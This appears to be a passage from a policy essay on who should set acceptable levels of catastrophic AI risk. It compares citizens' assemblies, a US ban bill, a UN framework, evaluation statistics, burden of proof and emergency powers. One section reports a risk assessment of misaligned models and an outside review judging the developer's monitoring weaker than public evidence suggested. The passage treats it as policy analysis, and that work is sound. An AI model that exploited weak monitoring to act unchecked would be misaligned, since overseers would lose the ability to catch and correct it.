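In such a race, companies need to be reassured about their rivals more than they need to be coerced. Landemore and Tang argue that when companies hire the evaluators and set the thresholds, the evaluators "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". They therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made a similar proposal three years earlier.

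In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay with Tang, Landemore proposed that AI companies first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a global assembly, which the United Nations could convene. The result would not be legally binding, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

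Large consultations are possible. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in a week. But the participants weren't choosing an acceptable chance of catastrophe, which is much harder to agree on. Landemore accepts that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models might distort what people tell them. It would also be odd for companies to run the consultation about their own limits.

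In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set the acceptable level of risk. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Listing the forbidden traits in a bill leaves the main decision to people voters can remove. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but that doesn't mean they support a ban. The list would go out of date quickly, and an article in the magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would already criminalise today's AI. Officials would have to judge whether a system had a forbidden trait, so the experts would still have a good deal of power.

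On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A year is very little time for a treaty, and he left governments to negotiate the limits.

None of the four proposals fully settles who would choose, apply and overrule the limit, so parts of this comparison are the likeliest reading:

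| Proposal | Who chooses the limit | Who applies it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation-style testing** | Congress names the dangers, and the regulator probably sets the levels | A government agency or licensed private evaluators | Courts and Congress |
| **Global citizens' assembly** | Citizens from around the world | Independent evaluators with access to the companies | No one formally, but governments can ignore the assembly |
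| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Congress, by listing forbidden traits | Federal officials, probably in the new department | Courts and later Congresses |
| **UN framework** | Governments, by negotiation | An independent oversight body | Any government, by staying out |

Foreigners would have no vote under the first and third proposals, though both could have the force of law. The assembly would include foreigners but couldn't enforce its decisions. A treaty could include them and have the force of law if the countries that build frontier AI joined it. Amodei's proposal is the closest to a workable split between setting the acceptable risk and applying it, and Congress could improve it by setting the acceptable level of each danger.

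### Measurement also needs judgement

Even if Congress chose the levels, the experts would still make some value judgements. Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that helps with a dangerous request more than 1% of the time. Evaluators make 300 such requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be:

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 4.9%

An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure can therefore pass the model, while one who wants to be 99% sure has to keep testing until the model has refused about 460 times in a row. Both are obeying the law, and neither has made a mistake.

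The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so we should demand stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. An evaluator who requires 95% confidence is partly deciding how to weigh a dangerous release against a needless delay.

Legislators can and should choose the level of confidence too, but they can't foresee every choice evaluators will have to make, such as which requests to try, how much help counts as dangerous, and whether a test on a simulated network is evidence about a real one. The best remedy is probably for evaluators to publish these choices with their reasons, so that critics can object and legislators can change the instructions. If some details would help an attacker, evaluators could share them privately with a few members of parliament.

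### When the evidence is too weak

A larger problem is that nobody may be able to tell whether a system exceeds the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* separates problems caused by developers not following accepted practice from those where scientists haven't agreed on what good practice is. A regulator can fix the first kind by enforcing the rules, but enforcement won't produce a scientific consensus.

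Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but gives a formal model only for the first. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in those settings as low.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this rating in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

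Suppose the law had set a limit of 1%, and the regulator got a review like this one. The risk is probably below the limit, but nobody can be sure. The company can go ahead with the release if the law requires the regulator to prove that the risk is too high, but it has to wait if the law requires the company to prove that the risk is low enough. American law puts the burden of proof on the regulator for most dietary supplements and on the company for new medicines. So legislators have to choose who bears the burden of proof as well as the limit, and when the evidence is this weak, the burden of proof may matter more.

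METR's conclusion could also go out of date quickly. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, the regulator needs a new assessment for each more capable model.

Outside reviewers depend on what companies show them. For an earlier review in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the published report might have been too reassured. Assessing several companies together can also help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

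These companies volunteered to be audited. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (News From The States, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make such audits compulsory, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Compulsory access would give regulators better evidence but wouldn't make today's tests more reliable.

A weak measurement can also undermine cooperation between companies. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay to keep their group from crossing a disastrous threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. A legal limit could help by giving companies a shared line to stay behind, but the danger may begin before or after that line.

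### When events move faster than a legislature

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei observes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also warns against putting detailed requirements into law. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own policies, he thinks requirements that turn out to matter very little could easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks have no requirement at all.

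Legislators can partly avoid this by fixing the things that change slowly, such as the acceptable probability, the burden of proof and the division of costs, and letting the agency update its tests. They also need to reconsider the limit on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years. If they reconsidered it every few months, companies would lobby constantly and nobody would trust the limit to last, which is the commitment problem Majone described.

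The law must also specify what happens if the date passes without a vote. Companies gain by stalling the debate if the old limit expires, while opponents of AI gain if all releases become illegal. Both sides have less reason to delay if the old limit stays in force for a few more months, during which the legislature must vote.

An emergency may leave little time for deliberation. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, sensibly suggests that citizens should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and how far officials may go in an emergency, then review what the officials did. Citizens should not diagnose the incident themselves, because that takes specialised knowledge and sharing the details could create new dangers.

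Suppose an agency concludes that people are using a newly released model to build a biological weapon. The law could let the agency suspend the model immediately for 30 days. The suspension would then end unless the legislature voted to extend it. If the model turned out to be safe, the company would lose a month's sales, and a fund set up in advance could compensate its customers.

The people who use an emergency power should not also have the power to extend it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than forty years because American law lets the president do so with a yearly notice. Requiring a legislative vote would make renewal harder, though a frightened legislature might still extend a suspension without examining it closely.

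As another way to prepare, Mengesha proposes that companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans with a public registry. The plans would set out what they would do in particular scenarios and what evidence would make them act. Before a crisis, a regulator could then discover that two companies were each relying on the other to shut down first, and legislators could debate specific plans.

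### Voters deciding for foreigners

All of these remedies assume that a legislature has the right to choose the limit. But if Congress allowed a 1% risk of human extinction, the expected number of deaths would be about 80 million. About 77 million of those deaths would be in other countries, whose citizens do not vote for Congress.

*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that a country can't govern nuclear weapons democratically by itself, because their use would affect people all over the world, who should therefore have a say. This goes further than Dahl, who was mainly asking whether experts or citizens should rule within a country. But his principle that people's interests are safe only when they can defend them seems to apply to foreigners too.

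Leaving foreigners out of the decision can also make a limit too strict. If Congress banned a system that could design a malaria vaccine, American voters would gain safety and lose very little, while African parents would lose a great deal. Including more people would make the choice fairer, but it might not make the limit stricter.

If states already have a duty to regulate AI, as Druzin and colleagues argue, international law gives foreigners some protection. But a duty to reduce a risk doesn't specify whether 1% or 0.01% is low enough.

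A global vote on acceptable risk would face a dispute over whether to count people or countries. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population would have about 180 members from India, 40 from the United States and none from many small countries. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. Either method might produce a limit that the US and Chinese governments would refuse to follow, and most of the companies it would have to restrain are under their jurisdiction.

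A country can still consult foreigners without letting them block its decisions. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, a government planning a project likely to cause serious harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify the countries at risk and let their citizens comment. It must take the comments into account, but it makes the final decision. Countries that build frontier AI could do the same before they set or loosen a limit, and could let foreign evaluators check the measurements. This would give foreigners much less power than a vote, but these countries could start next year without waiting for a universal treaty.
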